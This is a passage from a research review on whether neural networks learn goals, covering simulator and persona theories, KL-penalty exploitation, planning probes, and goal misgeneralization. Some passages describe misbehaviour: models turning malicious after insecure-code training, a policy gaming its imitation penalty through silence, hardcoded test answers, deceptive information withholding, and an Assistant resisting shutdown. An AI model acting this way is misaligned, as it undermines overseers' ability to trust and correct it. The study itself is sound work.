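To compare the two, Wu and colleagues trained some networks "myopically", blocking the training signal from later tokens to earlier computations. A small network with the design of GPT-2, a 2019 language model, reached a loss of 3.28 with ordinary training and 3.40 with myopic training. A version that couldn't look back at earlier tokens had a loss of 5.33. The myopic network kept about 94% of the benefit of looking back, which favours the breadcrumbs explanation. But on an artificial task designed to require preparation, ordinary networks did well while myopic ones did little or no better than always answering zero. Pre-caching also mattered more in larger networks, though the largest had only 2.8 billion parameters.

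Later work has found other ways for such computations to develop. In *Understanding the Emergence of Seemingly Useless Features in Next-Token Predictors*, Rofin, Naghiyev and Hahn (2026) examined why a network trained to predict legal moves in Othello keeps track of squares that don't affect the next move. They traced this partly to pre-caching but more to circuit sharing, in which the network learns a computation where it is useful and then carries it out at every position in the sequence. How far ahead a network prepares also depends on the task. *Internal Planning in Language Models* (2025) reports that networks trained on an artificial grammar mostly prepared for the next few tokens, whereas networks trained to find paths also prepared for later ones.

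A network can prepare for a later word without steering toward it. Working out early how a sentence will probably end can help it predict the ending, but in pretraining this does not make that ending more likely to occur.

### The predictor and its characters

People write for reasons, and a good predictor has to take those reasons into account. *Language Models as Agent Models* (Andreas, 2022) shows how this could work with an imaginary encyclopedia. Some of the encyclopedia's writers believe one set of statements, some believe another, and some believe everything in both, including the contradictions. Andreas generated 10,000 articles of ten statements each and trained a small network to predict them, without labels showing who wrote each one.

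Of the articles the network produced, 31% fitted the first kind of author, 33% the second, and the rest only the third. Halfway through an article, a simple calculation on the network's internal values could identify the kind of author with 98% accuracy. Setting those values at the start to their average for the first kind of author made the network produce that author's statements 89% of the time. The network could write as an author with consistent beliefs without having consistent beliefs as a whole.

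This experiment was about beliefs. For intentions, Andreas cites a network that other researchers had trained on 82 million Amazon reviews. A single unit tracked whether the reviewer was praising the product or complaining, and changing that unit changed the tone of the reviews the network wrote. Expressing an opinion is a much simpler aim than carrying out a long plan, so this is limited evidence that networks represent goals in general.

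*Simulators*, a 2022 essay by the pseudonymous writer janus, calls the language model a simulator and the characters it produces simulacra, which became the usual terms for this view. Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds (2023), in *Role-Play with Large Language Models*, develop the idea with the game of twenty questions. A chatbot asked to think of an object can give consistent answers without picking one, then name an object that fits them at the end. If the person regenerates that last reply, the chatbot will sometimes name a different object that fits the same answers. Shanahan and colleagues think a chatbot's character works similarly, with many characters still possible at any point in a conversation and each new line ruling some of them out.

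The example fits today's models less well than those of 2023. Shanahan and colleagues note that a chatbot could commit to an object by writing it down in a hidden monologue, and many models now write out their reasoning before they answer. Their paper also covers only base models, before any reinforcement learning. They say that the simulator in this case has no agency, beliefs or goals of its own, though its characters can appear to have them.

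Marks and colleagues at Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, extend the idea to finished chatbots. According to their persona selection model, pretraining teaches a network to simulate many characters, and later training refines one of them, called the Assistant. They predict what a training example will teach by asking what sort of character would give the response it contains.

This view explains some surprising results. When researchers trained models to write insecure code in answer to ordinary requests, the models also began to express a desire to harm people or take over the world. Careless or malicious programmers are more likely than others to write such code, so training on it makes a malicious Assistant more plausible. Inoculation prompting, in which the training prompts ask for insecure code, prevented this effect, because a helpful character would also write insecure code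 if asked. When Marks and colleagues started Claude Opus 4's reasoning with words about hiding a secret goal, the model continued that its goal was making paperclips, a stock example in writing about dangerous AI. They find it extremely implausible that the model's later training encouraged this answer.

Researchers have also found signs of these characters inside models. In GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, a pattern of activity that strongly controls this kind of broad misbehaviour also appears when the model reads quotations from morally questionable characters. Marks and colleagues caution that patterns inherited from pretraining may be easier to interpret than new ones, which would lead researchers to find a disproportionate number of inherited patterns.

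### Whose goals they are

If these accounts are right, "the model's goal" could refer to the predictor or to the character. When a language model writes a story about a general planning an invasion, the general's goal helps explain what he does next. But the predictor would also write the invasion's failure if the story pointed that way, because training adjusted it to predict text accurately, whatever the outcome of the invasion.

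The two can be harder to separate in a finished chatbot. Marks and colleagues describe a range of possibilities:

- The network has alien goals of its own and plays the Assistant as a means to them. People often call this the "shoggoth" view, after a fictional monster.
- The network has learned to choose which character to present, and its choices serve an end that no character has. This is the "router" view.
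- The network runs its characters as an operating system runs programs, and only the characters have goals.

The router view is the least familiar. Suppose a network can simulate Alice, who knows about events up to 2025, and Bob, whose knowledge ends in 2020. Developers train it to answer questions well but to deny knowing anything about the 2024 Olympics. It could learn to simulate Alice most of the time and switch to Bob for questions about those Olympics. Bob truthfully says he doesn't know, and nobody asks Alice, so neither character lies even though the system withholds information it has. Someone who studied only the characters' motives would miss this.

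The imitation view can also be compatible with the view that models seek reward. Turner thinks models may act out a stereotype of an AI that always tries to get reward. If so, the model would be imitating a character that seeks reward, and it would have learned that character from text.

### Russell's reply

In the *Written Statement of Stuart Russell* (2023), prepared for a US Senate forum, Russell accepts that language models don't fit his usual description of AI, since developers train them "not to achieve specific objectives but to imitate humans". He thinks this is worse than the problem of King Midas, whose wish was at least known, because a language model may absorb human goals that we can't identify, and we can't tell when they might become active.

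Russell's reason is that people with purposes wrote the text. In a CNN interview, also in 2023, he says that a system trained to imitate such people will naturally end up with similar kinds of goals. But he also says there that all AI technology so far is based on putting in a fixed objective. The two statements are consistent only if the fixed objective is the training objective and the goals he fears are ones the network learned. Russell has moved close to Hubinger and colleagues on this point, since he too locates the danger in goals that nobody specified.

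In his 2023 talk *How Not To Destroy the World With AI*, Russell considers whether imitating people might align AI with them almost by accident, and says it depends on the type of goal the system learns. Common goals, such as painting a wall or protecting the climate, leave everyone content no matter who achieves them. Indexical goals refer to whoever has them. Russell wants to drink coffee, and a robot that copied this goal literally would drink the coffee itself, whereas a helpful robot would learn that Russell likes coffee and make him a cup. A capable machine that copied a person's wish to rule the universe would be far more dangerous. Russell concludes that "Imitation learning is not alignment" because people have many indexical goals.

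The conclusion is sound if it means that good imitation doesn't guarantee good goals. It is less clear that imitation makes a network adopt the goals it learns about. A network trained on Russell's remarks could predict that he will ask for coffee by representing him as wanting it. The cross-entropy loss doesn't favour a network that wants coffee over one that only represents Russell's desire for it.

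However, this defence is weaker for a character that can act. Shanahan and colleagues concede that once a chatbot can send email or use other tools, the distinction between pretending to act for itself and really doing so "starts to look a little moot". A goal about oneself also changes when a character adopts it. When a person writes "I don't want to be replaced", "I" refers to that person, but if the Assistant adopts the goal, "I" refers to an AI. Unlike Russell's coffee robot, the Assistant might then resist a shutdown without calculating its score, because characters in its position usually do.

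How often this happens depends on which characters training leads the model to imitate. People also write about making coffee for each other, and a model could imitate that instead. Common goals aren't automatically safe either. A machine that copied only the goal of protecting the climate, without everything else people care about, would have the kind of incomplete objective that Russell has long warned about.

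### Staying close to an imitator

In reinforcement learning, developers rely on imitation as a safeguard when they penalize a policy for moving away from the earlier model. In the yes-or-no example, the penalty keeps the policy from always saying "yes". If β is 1, the policy that scores best says "yes" 86% of the time, compared with 70% for the imitator. If β is 0.25, it says "yes" 99% of the time.

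*RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (Cohen, Bengio, Russell and colleagues, 2024) argues that this safeguard is weaker than it looks, because the penalty measures distance from a model of people rather than from the people themselves.

Suppose that in some unfamiliar situation, people would never press a certain button. The training data doesn't establish this, so the imitator gives pressing the button a probability of 1 in 1,000. It still imitates people very well, since its expected loss is only 0.001 above the minimum. Now suppose reinforcement learning produces a policy that always presses the button. This policy's distance from the imitator is ln(1,000), or about 6.9, which a moderate penalty may allow if the reward is large enough. But the policy is infinitely far from the people, because they would never press the button.

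Cohen and colleagues prove a more general result for an ideal imitator that considers every hypothesis a computer could express and favours the simple ones. One hypothesis is that people will behave as usual until a particular event first happens, and will then do whatever gets the most reward. Past behaviour is no evidence against this hypothesis, because the event hasn't happened yet. If the addition takes 20 bits to describe, the imitator must give the hypothesis a probability of at least about one in a million. A policy can therefore switch to maximizing reward after the event and incur a one-time penalty of no more than about 14 nats for diverging from the imitator, however long it continues. More training data helps only very slowly, because simple events that have never happened before keep occurring. Cohen and colleagues compare this with the unfamiliar road conditions that self-driving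 cars still meet after training on enormous datasets.

In an experiment with Mixtral, an open language model, the researchers trained a policy to play a teacher and rewarded it when a student's replies sounded positive. Mixtral played the student and also served as the imitator that the teacher had to stay close to. The teacher could move a total distance of up to 20 from Mixtral over each conversation.

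The teacher learned to say nothing. The student then said nothing either, and the scoring program counted its empty replies as neutral, which earned a reward of 0.5. The teacher used much of its allowed distance from Mixtral early, to establish the silence. Staying silent then added little distance, because Mixtral predicts that a silent conversation will stay silent. With a limit of 10, the teacher was silent less consistently. A distance of 10 still corresponds to something Mixtral would do about once in 22,000 conversations, and the researchers doubt that real teachers behave this way even that often. When another language model compared transcripts, it preferred Mixtral's own teaching to that of the teacher with a limit of 20 in 89% of cases.

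The experiment supports only part of the theory. It shows that a policy can exploit simple behaviour to which an imitator assigns some probability. But in the proof, the behaviour is simple because "get the most reward" is a short description, whereas silence is simple for other reasons. The experiment also involved only a few training runs, and the researchers say that their models were too weak to test the theory directly. This kind of penalty is still useful because it keeps a policy away from anything to which the imitator assigns almost no probability.

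Cohen and colleagues propose a more cautious imitator. For each action, it would use the lowest probability assigned by any hypothesis that remains credible. If one credible hypothesis assigned zero probability to a person pressing the button, the imitator would never press it. These lowest probabilities would often add up to less than 1, and the imitator would ask a person for help with probability equal to the remainder. This would remove the problem in theory, but nobody knows how to build a practical version.

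### When reinforcement learning follows imitation

Reinforcement learning removes the protection against steering. The model writes the text itself, and its score can depend on the whole response, so training makes words more likely when they lead to a high-scoring ending. A coding agent may earn more reward by reading an error message before editing a file, because the message helps it with later steps. The training objective also no longer favours imitating people. A solution that passes every test earns the full reward even if no programmer would write it.

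The most capable current models go through a lot of this training, and there is direct evidence that they are not pure predictors afterwards. Marks and colleagues gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 a message in which a person is about to toss a coin. If it lands heads, the model will get a harmless probability problem. If it lands tails, it will have to help poison a city's water. The model had to continue the person's message, not reply as the Assistant. It continued with "heads" 88% of the time and "tails" 1%, whereas a good predictor would give them about equal chances. Averaged over many versions of the test, the base model gave each outcome about 50%.

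This doesn't establish that the network itself wants anything, or that it would choose consistently in other tests. Training may have made the Assistant's preferences influence everything the network writes. The finished models still resemble predictors in other ways. When Claude Opus 4.6 was asked for a poem about cats without the usual chat formatting, it treated the request as part of a data file and wrote the rest of the file.

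It is uncertain how far reinforcement learning can move a model from its starting point. Some developers think it mostly brings out abilities that the model already had. Marks and colleagues report mixed evidence. In one study, language models struggled to learn encryption methods that were rare in their pretraining data, but in another, small models seemed to learn to solve hard chess puzzles from scratch. They expect that much more training after pretraining will give networks more opportunity to develop goals that don't come from any character. They have the impression that the persona account did not become less accurate in 2025, when this training grew substantially, but they report no measurement.

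Reinforcement learning can produce goal-directed behaviour without any imitation. Networks that started with random weights and saw no human games have learned to play chess and Go better than any person. A coding agent learns first from human text and then from whether its programs work, so its goals, if it has any, could come from either stage of training.

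## Evidence on whether trained networks plan and hold consistent preferences

Hubinger and colleagues expect some trained networks to search through options using an internal objective, whereas Belrose and Pope expect networks to learn a collection of habits. Researchers have tested these expectations by looking inside networks and studying their choices.

"Planning" can mean several things. *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban* (Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues, 2024) defines a plan as a sequence of future actions, and search as generating several full or partial plans, predicting each one's outcome, and choosing the one with the highest value. A network could have a plan without searching for it, just as a commuter knows the next three turns on a familiar route without considering any others. A mesa-optimizer must also represent a goal and use it to score its options.

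Researchers look for plans and preferences in a network's activations, the numbers it computes while processing an input. A probe is a simple model trained separately to predict a particular fact from the activations, such as where a game piece will go next. A network may not use all the information a probe can extract, so researchers also change the activations and observe how the network behaves.

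### A goal that researchers can move

*Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (Mini, Grietzer et al., 2023) studied a network trained with reinforcement learning to find cheese in a maze. During training, the cheese was always in the top-right part of the maze. When it was elsewhere, the network sometimes went to the cheese and sometimes to the top-right corner.

About halfway through the network, the activations form 128 grids, called channels, whose squares correspond to areas of the maze. In 11 of these channels, the activations were high wherever the cheese was. When the researchers raised one of the 32,768 activations at that stage, for a spot without cheese, the network often headed for that part of the maze and ignored the real cheese.

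The channels might have carried some other information about the maze, so the researchers also replaced the channels' activations with ones from a different maze. They then checked the network's most likely move at the point where the paths to the cheese and the corner separate. The replacement changed that move in 40% of cases when the cheese was in a different place in the second maze, but in only 11% when it was in the same place.

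The network therefore represents a place to go, and this representation influences its behaviour. It resembles the goal slot that Belrose and Pope doubted networks have, since editing it makes the network use its maze-solving ability to reach a different place. However, the edits worked less well than moving the cheese itself, and they worked poorly for places far from the usual route to the corner. The network's choice between cheese and corner also depended on the layout. Predictions from three distance measurements were correct in 82% of mazes, compared with 71% for always guessing "cheese". Mini and colleagues describe the network as having several goals that apply in different contexts, but Belrose and Pope could describe the same behaviour as habits. The experiments also don't show how the network finds a route, including whether it searches for one.

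### Looking ahead in chess

The chess program Leela Chess Zero, like AlphaZero, combines a network with a search that its designers wrote. In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (2024), Jenner, Kapur and colleagues, including Russell, examined the network without the search.

The researchers used about 22,500 chess puzzles that the network could solve but a weaker version could not. In one, White gives up a knight on g6, Black captures it with a pawn, and White moves a rook to h4 for checkmate. The network keeps separate activations for each of the 64 squares, so the researchers could replace one square's activations at a time with those from a slightly different position in which the winning move looked weaker.

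Replacing the activations for the square of White's second move, h4 in this example, made the network much less likely to play the correct first move. In one middle layer, the average effect would reduce a probability of 50% to 13%. Excluding the squares the researchers expected to matter, the most important square in each puzzle had an average effect that would reduce 50% only to about 37%. A probe also identified White's second move with 92% accuracy, compared with 15% with the same method on an untrained network.

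The network therefore represents a later move and uses it to choose the present one. Jenner and colleagues did not test whether it compares different lines of play. *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (Cruz, 2025) reports evidence that it considers several lines and can process information about positions up to seven moves ahead, though this varies greatly between positions. The network's training data came from an earlier version of Leela that did search. Training rewarded the network for predicting which moves that search would favour, so it encouraged look-ahead more directly than most training does.

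The network sometimes finds the winning move but doesn't play it. Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025), in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, worked out which move the network would have played if its computation had stopped at each of its 15 layers. They collected 8,648 puzzles in which an intermediate layer favoured the correct move but the final output did not. The tests Jenner's group used indicated that the network was still looking ahead in these puzzles. The correct line usually involved a sacrifice, and the last layers replaced it with something safer. When the researchers altered the activations to make the network less cautious, it solved 72% of these puzzles.

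The training objective wasn't responsible for the mistakes. When Sandmann and colleagues ran the search that generates Leela's training targets on the same puzzles, it put an average of 93% of its weight on the correct move. They think such positions probably never came up in training, where caution was usually sensible. The network had apparently learned a preference for safety that helped it score well on familiar positions but led it away from the training objective on these puzzles.

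The network also estimates who will win from any position. In 97% of these puzzles, its estimate was more favorable after the correct move than after the move it chose. An agent that chose its moves by those estimates would have played correctly. But the network evaluates only the current position, so it doesn't have both estimates when it chooses a move. Leela's external search compares them, and with enough search the full program finds the correct moves.

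### Finding routes in Sokoban

Better evidence of search comes from Sokoban, a puzzle in which an agent pushes boxes onto targets in a walled grid. The agent can't pull a box, so one careless push can make the puzzle unsolvable. Researchers trained a network on Sokoban with model-free reinforcement learning, without giving it a planner or any search results to copy. The network processes the board several times before each move, which gives it a chance to form a plan.

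Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, require a planner to form plans, evaluate them by predicting their consequences, and act under their influence. They used probes to read, for each square, which way the agent would next enter it and which way it would next push a box off it. Together, these readings usually formed connected routes from boxes to targets. The routes grew forward from the boxes and backward from the targets, and the network sometimes dropped a route that turned out to be blocked. When they made the agent stand still for five steps, its plans improved.

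To test whether the plans guided the agent's actions, Bush and colleagues built levels with a short route, which the agent normally took, and a long one. They then changed the agent's activations to mark the short route as one it would never take and to point it toward the long one. Depending on the layer they changed, the agent took the long route in 90% to 99% of levels. A similar change made it push a box the long way round in 56% to 81% of levels. Random changes of about the same size worked at most about a third of the time.

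It was less clear whether the network compared plans. In 2024, Taufeeque and colleagues could predict its box movements up to 50 steps ahead with over 90% accuracy, but they found no mechanism for choosing between competing plans. They concluded, with low confidence, that it didn't search. Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, later traced much of the mechanism:

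1. Certain channels store the direction in which a box will leave each square.
2. The network's weights extend these routes a square at a time from the boxes and the targets.
3. When a route runs into an obstacle, negative values spread back along it and erase it.
4. When two routes conflict, the one with the stronger activations suppresses the other.

When the researchers removed the connections that caused the suppression, both routes stayed active. Clearing the information stored in the 59 channels that held the plan cut the share of levels solved by 58%, whereas clearing 37 other channels cut it by 11%. The main features of the mechanism also appeared in four other networks that the researchers trained separately.

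Taufeeque and colleagues conclude that the network is a mesa-optimizer. It generates alternatives and chooses between them, and the strength of a route works somewhat like a score, because targets raise it and obstacles lower it. It is less clear whether this score counts as a represented objective, because some of the network's preferences come from the way its routes grow.

In Sokoban, the training reward subtracts 0.1 for every step, so a route that takes four extra steps should score 0.4 less. How strongly the network represents each route doesn't reflect this penalty. The network usually takes the shorter route because that route connects a box to a target sooner and then suppresses the longer one. The researchers used this to make the agent take the longer of two routes. The network had therefore learned to plan by a criterion that usually agreed with the training objective but wasn't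 the same. The difference is harmless in Sokoban, but it is the kind of mismatch that Hubinger and colleagues predicted.

It is uncertain how far this result extends. The network's grid-shaped activations suit a board game, and Bush and colleagues say it is still unknown whether a generic agent can learn to plan in a generic environment. Planning also doesn't necessarily give an agent a reason to resist correction. The Sokoban network plans only movements on a board, so its plans can't take a shutdown into account.

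### Choosing a rhyme before writing the line

Language models can represent almost anything people write about, including shutdowns, but researchers have found only short-range planning in their activations. Most of this evidence comes from rhyming couplets. When Claude 3.5 Haiku, an Anthropic model, finishes the first line of a couplet, activations for possible rhymes appear before it begins the second. In a test on 25 poems, researchers added the activation pattern for "rabbit" or "green" at this point. The model ended its next line with the corresponding word 70% of the time, and it changed the rest of the line to lead up to it.

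Ma and Rui (2026), in *Where's the Plan?*, also looked for planning in three families of open models. The first line of one prompt ends with "fright", so a suitable second line might end with "night". In the largest model of each family, a probe at the line break could often predict the coming rhyme. In ordinary text, similar probes predicted the word eight tokens ahead no better than a guess based on how common each word is.

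They then replaced the activations at the line break with ones from a poem that had a different rhyme. Google's Gemma-3-27B switched to the other rhyme up to 63% of the time, though this figure comes from only five pairs of poems. Qwen3-32B and Llama-3.1-70B almost never switched. Replacing the activations at the last word of the first line did change the rhyme in Qwen and Llama. Both models apparently kept using the activations at that word and made little use of the rhyme information at the line break, even though a probe could read it there.

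*(How) Do LLMs Plan in One Forward Pass?* uses a stricter test, under which a model plans only if its representation of a later word helps to produce both that word and the earlier words that prepare for it. For example, a model that is going to write "accountant" should first write "an", not "a". Some models passed simple tests of this kind. When writing couplets, models often identified a rhyme early, but even large ones seldom planned far ahead. *What's the plan?* uses a looser test and finds that researchers can steer the rhymes of many models. The two results are compatible because a model can change its rhyme without preparing the rest of the line for it.

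When a model chooses an ending and writes toward it, it is pursuing an outcome, but that outcome is only a word in a poem, not a low loss or a high reward. The model may have learned to do this by imitation, since people who write couplets often think of the rhyme first.

These experiments provide little evidence about the longer plans of current AI agents, because such agents can plan in writing. If a coding agent compares several patches in its written reasoning, the system as a whole is searching, even if no single pass through the network performs a search. The agent may even state a goal in that reasoning. Taufeeque and colleagues wrote in 2025 that modern agents appear to reason, but that it was unresolved whether they internally optimize a goal.

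### Whether choices fit a single set of preferences

Russell's picture of a rational agent requires more than planning. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem applies to an agent whose preferences meet four conditions:

- Completeness: given any two outcomes, the agent prefers one or is indifferent between them.
- Transitivity: if it prefers A to B and B to C, it prefers A to C.
- Independence: if it prefers A to B, it also prefers a gamble that might give A to the same gamble with B in A's place.
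- Continuity: if it ranks B between A and C, some gamble between A and C is exactly as good as B.

To predict what an agent will do in new situations, we also need its preferences to be stable and its actions to serve them. The maze network doesn't have a stable preference for cheese, since what it goes for depends on the layout. The chess network's choices don't reliably follow its own estimates of who will win.

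*Utility Engineering* (2025) tests whether language models have consistent preferences. The researchers ask a model to choose between two outcomes at a time, then look for a set of numbers, called utilities, that would explain its choices. A simple way to do this is to use the formula for reward models described earlier, in which a difference of 1 point gives the higher-scoring option a 73% chance. Suppose a model chooses A over B 73% of the time and B over C 73% of the time. Utilities of 2, 1 and 0 would explain this, and with these utilities the formula gives an 88% chance of choosing A over C. If the model usually chooses C over A, no set of utilities will fit all three results. With 100 outcomes, there are 4,950 pairs to explain and only 99 independent differences in utility, so a close fit wouldn't happen automatically.

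*Utility Engineering* reports that more capable models have more coherent preferences. It also examines whether models value gambles as expected utility theory requires. The researchers interpret the results as evidence of value systems that developers didn't program, and suggest that adjusting a model's outward behaviour may not be enough to control it.

Utilities can fit a model's average choices well even when its individual choices are unstable. Language models' answers often depend on how a question is worded and which option comes first. Suppose a model chooses coffee over tea 95% of the time when coffee comes first, but only 35% of the time when it comes second. The average is 65%, which fits a mild preference for coffee, even though the order matters more than the drink. If a model always picked the first option, every average over both orders would be 50%, and equal utilities would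 fit perfectly. To establish that a preference is stable, researchers have to show how much individual choices change with order and wording. People's choices also depend on wording to some extent, so a model whose choices change in this way could still have preferences, though its utilities would be less useful for predicting what it will do.

A forced choice also makes preferences look more complete than they may be. A model that can't compare two outcomes still has to name one, and if it picks at random it will look indifferent. Researchers could distinguish indifference from an inability to compare by slightly improving one of the outcomes. An indifferent model should then choose the improved one, whereas a model that can't compare them may still choose at random.

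Coherent answers could also come from imitation. A model that plays one persona consistently will give consistent answers, and a more capable model may do this better, so greater consistency in more capable models doesn't show whether the preferences belong to anything beyond the persona. The answers also concern hypothetical choices. A coding agent could consistently say that it prefers sound software to passing tests and still hardcode the test answers when it has the chance.

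Russell's argument about the off switch doesn't depend on all the conditions of the theorem. An agent with gaps and contradictions in its preferences could still disable its switch if it predicted that a shutdown would stop its current task and acted on that prediction. But if the agent's preferences aren't stable, it is harder to infer that it would do the same in other situations.

### Measuring how strongly an agent pursues a goal

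Another approach is to choose a possible goal and measure how well it explains what an agent does. *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (2024) proposes a measure called maximum entropy goal-directedness. It compares two ways of predicting an agent's actions, one that assumes the agent pursues the goal with some degree of reliability and one that treats every action as equally likely:

goal-directedness = accuracy of the best prediction that assumes the goal − accuracy of a random guess

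Accuracy here means the average logarithm of the probability given to the agent's actual choice. Suppose an agent repeatedly chooses between two corridors, one of which leads to a door, and takes that corridor 90% of the time. The best prediction that assumes it wants to reach doors gives this choice a probability of 90%. In base-2 logarithms, the prediction's accuracy is −0.47, compared with −1 for a random guess, so the agent's goal-directedness is 0.53. It would be 1 if the agent always went to the door and 0 if it went there half the time.

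Such a measure has to exclude goals that we could attribute to anything. For example, we could describe a bottle cap as perfectly maximizing the goal of doing whatever it does. *Measuring Goal-Directedness* addresses this by letting researchers define goals in terms of outcomes, such as reaching a door, rather than the agent's own actions.

The result still depends on the situations researchers measure it in. In Hubinger and colleagues' mazes with red doors, an agent that heads for red things would score 1 for pursuing doors and 1 for pursuing red things. If researchers made the doors blue and put a red object in a randomly chosen corridor, the agent would still score 1 for red things but 0 for doors. So far the researchers have applied the measure only to simple policies in small experiments, though they also hope to use it on networks' internal activations.

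A low score can also mean that an agent lacks ability. *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models* (2025) therefore measures whether a model uses the abilities it has. Suppose we ask a model to build the tallest tower it can from a set of blocks, and separate tests of its measuring and stacking suggest it could reach 20 cm. If it reaches only 14 cm because it didn't measure most of the blocks, a lack of ability doesn't explain the shortfall. The researchers tested models from Google DeepMind, Anthropic and OpenAI on four main tasks, and most were not fully goal-directed. Those models date from early 2025 or before, so current ones may do better.

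*A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) reports that a language model agent coped well with changes that kept a task equally difficult, and with tasks that required an intermediate goal. However, irrelevant features that looked like goals affected its behaviour, whereas an agent that simply pursued its assigned goal would have ignored them.

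In tests like the tower task, the goal comes from the instructions, so even a perfect score wouldn't show that a model pursues its training objective. If following instructions usually earned reward in training, a model whose goal is to do what users ask and one whose goal is reward could build equally tall towers. To tell them apart, researchers would need a task in which the grader gives more reward for a shorter tower and the model has information about that grading rule.

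## Evidence on how far the training objective fixes what is learned

The Sokoban network learned to plan using a criterion that usually agreed with its reward but wasn't the same. In other experiments, researchers test more directly how closely networks follow their training objectives by changing the situations, the prompts, the grader or the order of training and observing what the network does.

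### How a small error can become a large one

The three kinds of error that Maier and colleagues use to explain why training falls short of the best possible score are the gaps between four functions. Suppose these functions have the following average losses across all the situations the network will meet in use:

| Function | Average loss in use |
|---|---|
| The best possible function | 0.10 |
| The best one this network can represent | 0.12 |
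| The one that best fits the training data | 0.17 |
| The one that training finds | 0.20 |

The approximation error is then 0.02, the estimation error 0.05 and the optimization error 0.03. Eliminating all three would take an infinitely large network, unlimited representative data and unlimited computation. The optimization error can be negative, although Maier and colleagues treat each error as zero or more. This can happen when developers stop training early, as they often do, and the resulting network does better on new data than the one that best fits the training data. But the sum of the three errors can't be negative, and realistic training almost never brings it to zero.

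The estimation error matters most here, because it changes what the algorithm optimizes. A small average error can hide a serious failure. Suppose a coding agent always fails on programs that convert between time zones, and these make up 0.1% of its training tasks. The failure adds only 0.1 percentage points to its error rate in training, but for a customer who needs such programs half the time, at least half the agent's work will be wrong. If the training tasks included no such programs, the failure wouldn't affect the training score at all.

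Maier and colleagues also argue that further optimization can make a system worse. This is a version of Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. Suppose the true quality of candidate networks follows a bell curve with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and we pick the network with the highest score. A network's score equals its quality, except that each network has a 1 in 1,000 chance of a flaw that adds 20 points to its score. If we pick from 100 candidates, the chosen network's average quality is about 2.3. If we pick from 1,000, that average falls to about 1.4, because there is a 63% chance that at least one candidate has the flaw, and a flawed candidate then always has the highest score.

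Whether more selection helps or harms depends on whether extreme errors in the score are more common than extreme quality. Maier and colleagues consider harm a plausible default for general-purpose AI and propose a limit on how far developers optimize it. However, the theorems they cite cover only certain families of probability distributions, and not knowing how common extreme errors are is no reason to think they are common. The argument is also about which networks score well, so it applies equally to networks that have no goals.

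### The coin at the end of the level

The best-known experiment on mismatched goals uses CoinRun, a simple video game. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained an agent that started at the left of each level and had to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. The only reward was 10 points for reaching the coin. During training, the coin was always at the right end of the level, next to a wall. When the researchers then put it in random places, the agent still dodged enemies and obstacles skilfully, but it generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level.

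This is called goal misgeneralization because the agent kept its abilities in the new situation but used them to pursue something other than what the reward function specified. If it had run into walls or stood still, the failure would have been a more ordinary loss of ability.

Counting coins can make an agent look better at seeking them than it is, because an agent running to the right bumps into many by accident. *CoinRun* (2023) later reported that an agent trained in the same way got the moved coin in 59.13% of levels. But a baseline agent got it in 55.50%, and the small difference may only mean that the trained agent was better at staying alive. In *Goal Misgeneralization*, Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022) made the coin invisible and found that their agent earned almost the same reward.

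A little variety in training greatly reduced the problem. When Langosco and colleagues placed the coin randomly in just 2% of the training levels, the agent became much more likely to go for it, and more variety helped further. Shah and colleagues found that varying the coin's position within the last fifth of each level was enough for the agent to seek coins anywhere. In a maze game where the cheese was always near the top-right corner, however, Langosco and colleagues had to let the cheese appear across quite a large area before the agent stopped relying on the corner.

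The CoinRun agent also contained a critic, a part of the network that estimates future reward and helps to train the policy. The critic's estimates were much higher at the end of the level than elsewhere, and it made no clear difference whether a coin was visible, even though the critic is the part we might most expect to represent the training objective. When the researchers let the agent pass through the end wall, the critic's estimate was highest just before the wall, but the policy kept moving right and went through it in all 114 cases. Training on the same reward had therefore produced different substitutes for the coin in the two parts of the system, the end wall in the critic and moving right in the policy.

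CoinRun is good evidence against the assumption that a trained agent pursues whatever its reward function specifies, but it doesn't show that reward has little influence. In the original training levels, the coin was always at the end, so reaching the coin and reaching the end earned the same reward. When 2% of the training levels had the coin somewhere else, the agent's behaviour moved toward the intended goal of reaching the coin.

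### An agent that ignores its own penalties

A network may fail to pursue reward even when its input includes the rewards it has received. Shah and colleagues describe an agent that had to visit coloured spheres in the right order in a three-dimensional world. It received a reward for each correct sphere and a penalty for each wrong one, and its past rewards were part of its input. During training, it often had a partner that visited the spheres in the correct order, and it learned to follow this partner.

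The researchers then replaced the partner with one that always went in a wrong order. The agent kept following, was penalized repeatedly, and scored far worse than an agent that moved at random. It had the information it needed to detect the mistake, but in training the partner had always gone in the right order. In Gwern's two-lever game, by contrast, the better lever kept changing, so training favoured a network that used its rewards to choose between them.

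Shah and colleagues define a goal by behaviour, so the agent can have the goal of following its partner without representing it as something it wants. They also caution that researchers designed many of the known examples to produce goal misgeneralization, so the examples show that it can happen but give little information about how often. The agent that followed its partner is somewhat stronger evidence than most, because other researchers had built it for a different purpose.

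### How earlier training shapes later goals

Developers train language models on several objectives in succession, so the last one may not be enough to predict what a model will do. *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* (Brown and Young, 2026) studied this with simple agents in mazes. Each agent earned a reward for reaching an object with a certain colour and shape, such as a red cross. The researchers trained 12 agents on one object each, then trained copies of them on a second object, for a total of 108 agents. They tested every agent on 276 pairs of objects, with 100 mazes for each pair.

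Nothing in training determined how an agent should choose between two unfamiliar objects, but the choices were fairly consistent. Brown and Young used some of an agent's choices to give each object a score, as in the studies of language models' preferences. In about 90% of the remaining pairs, the scores correctly predicted which object the agent would choose more often.

These preferences depended on more than the latest reward. Shape usually mattered more than colour, and crosses had the strongest effect. Agents still valued features of their first object after the second stage of training, even if the second object didn't share them. If the two objects shared a feature, the agents came to value it more and learned less about the second object's other feature. Reversing the order of the two stages could therefore produce an agent with quite different preferences.

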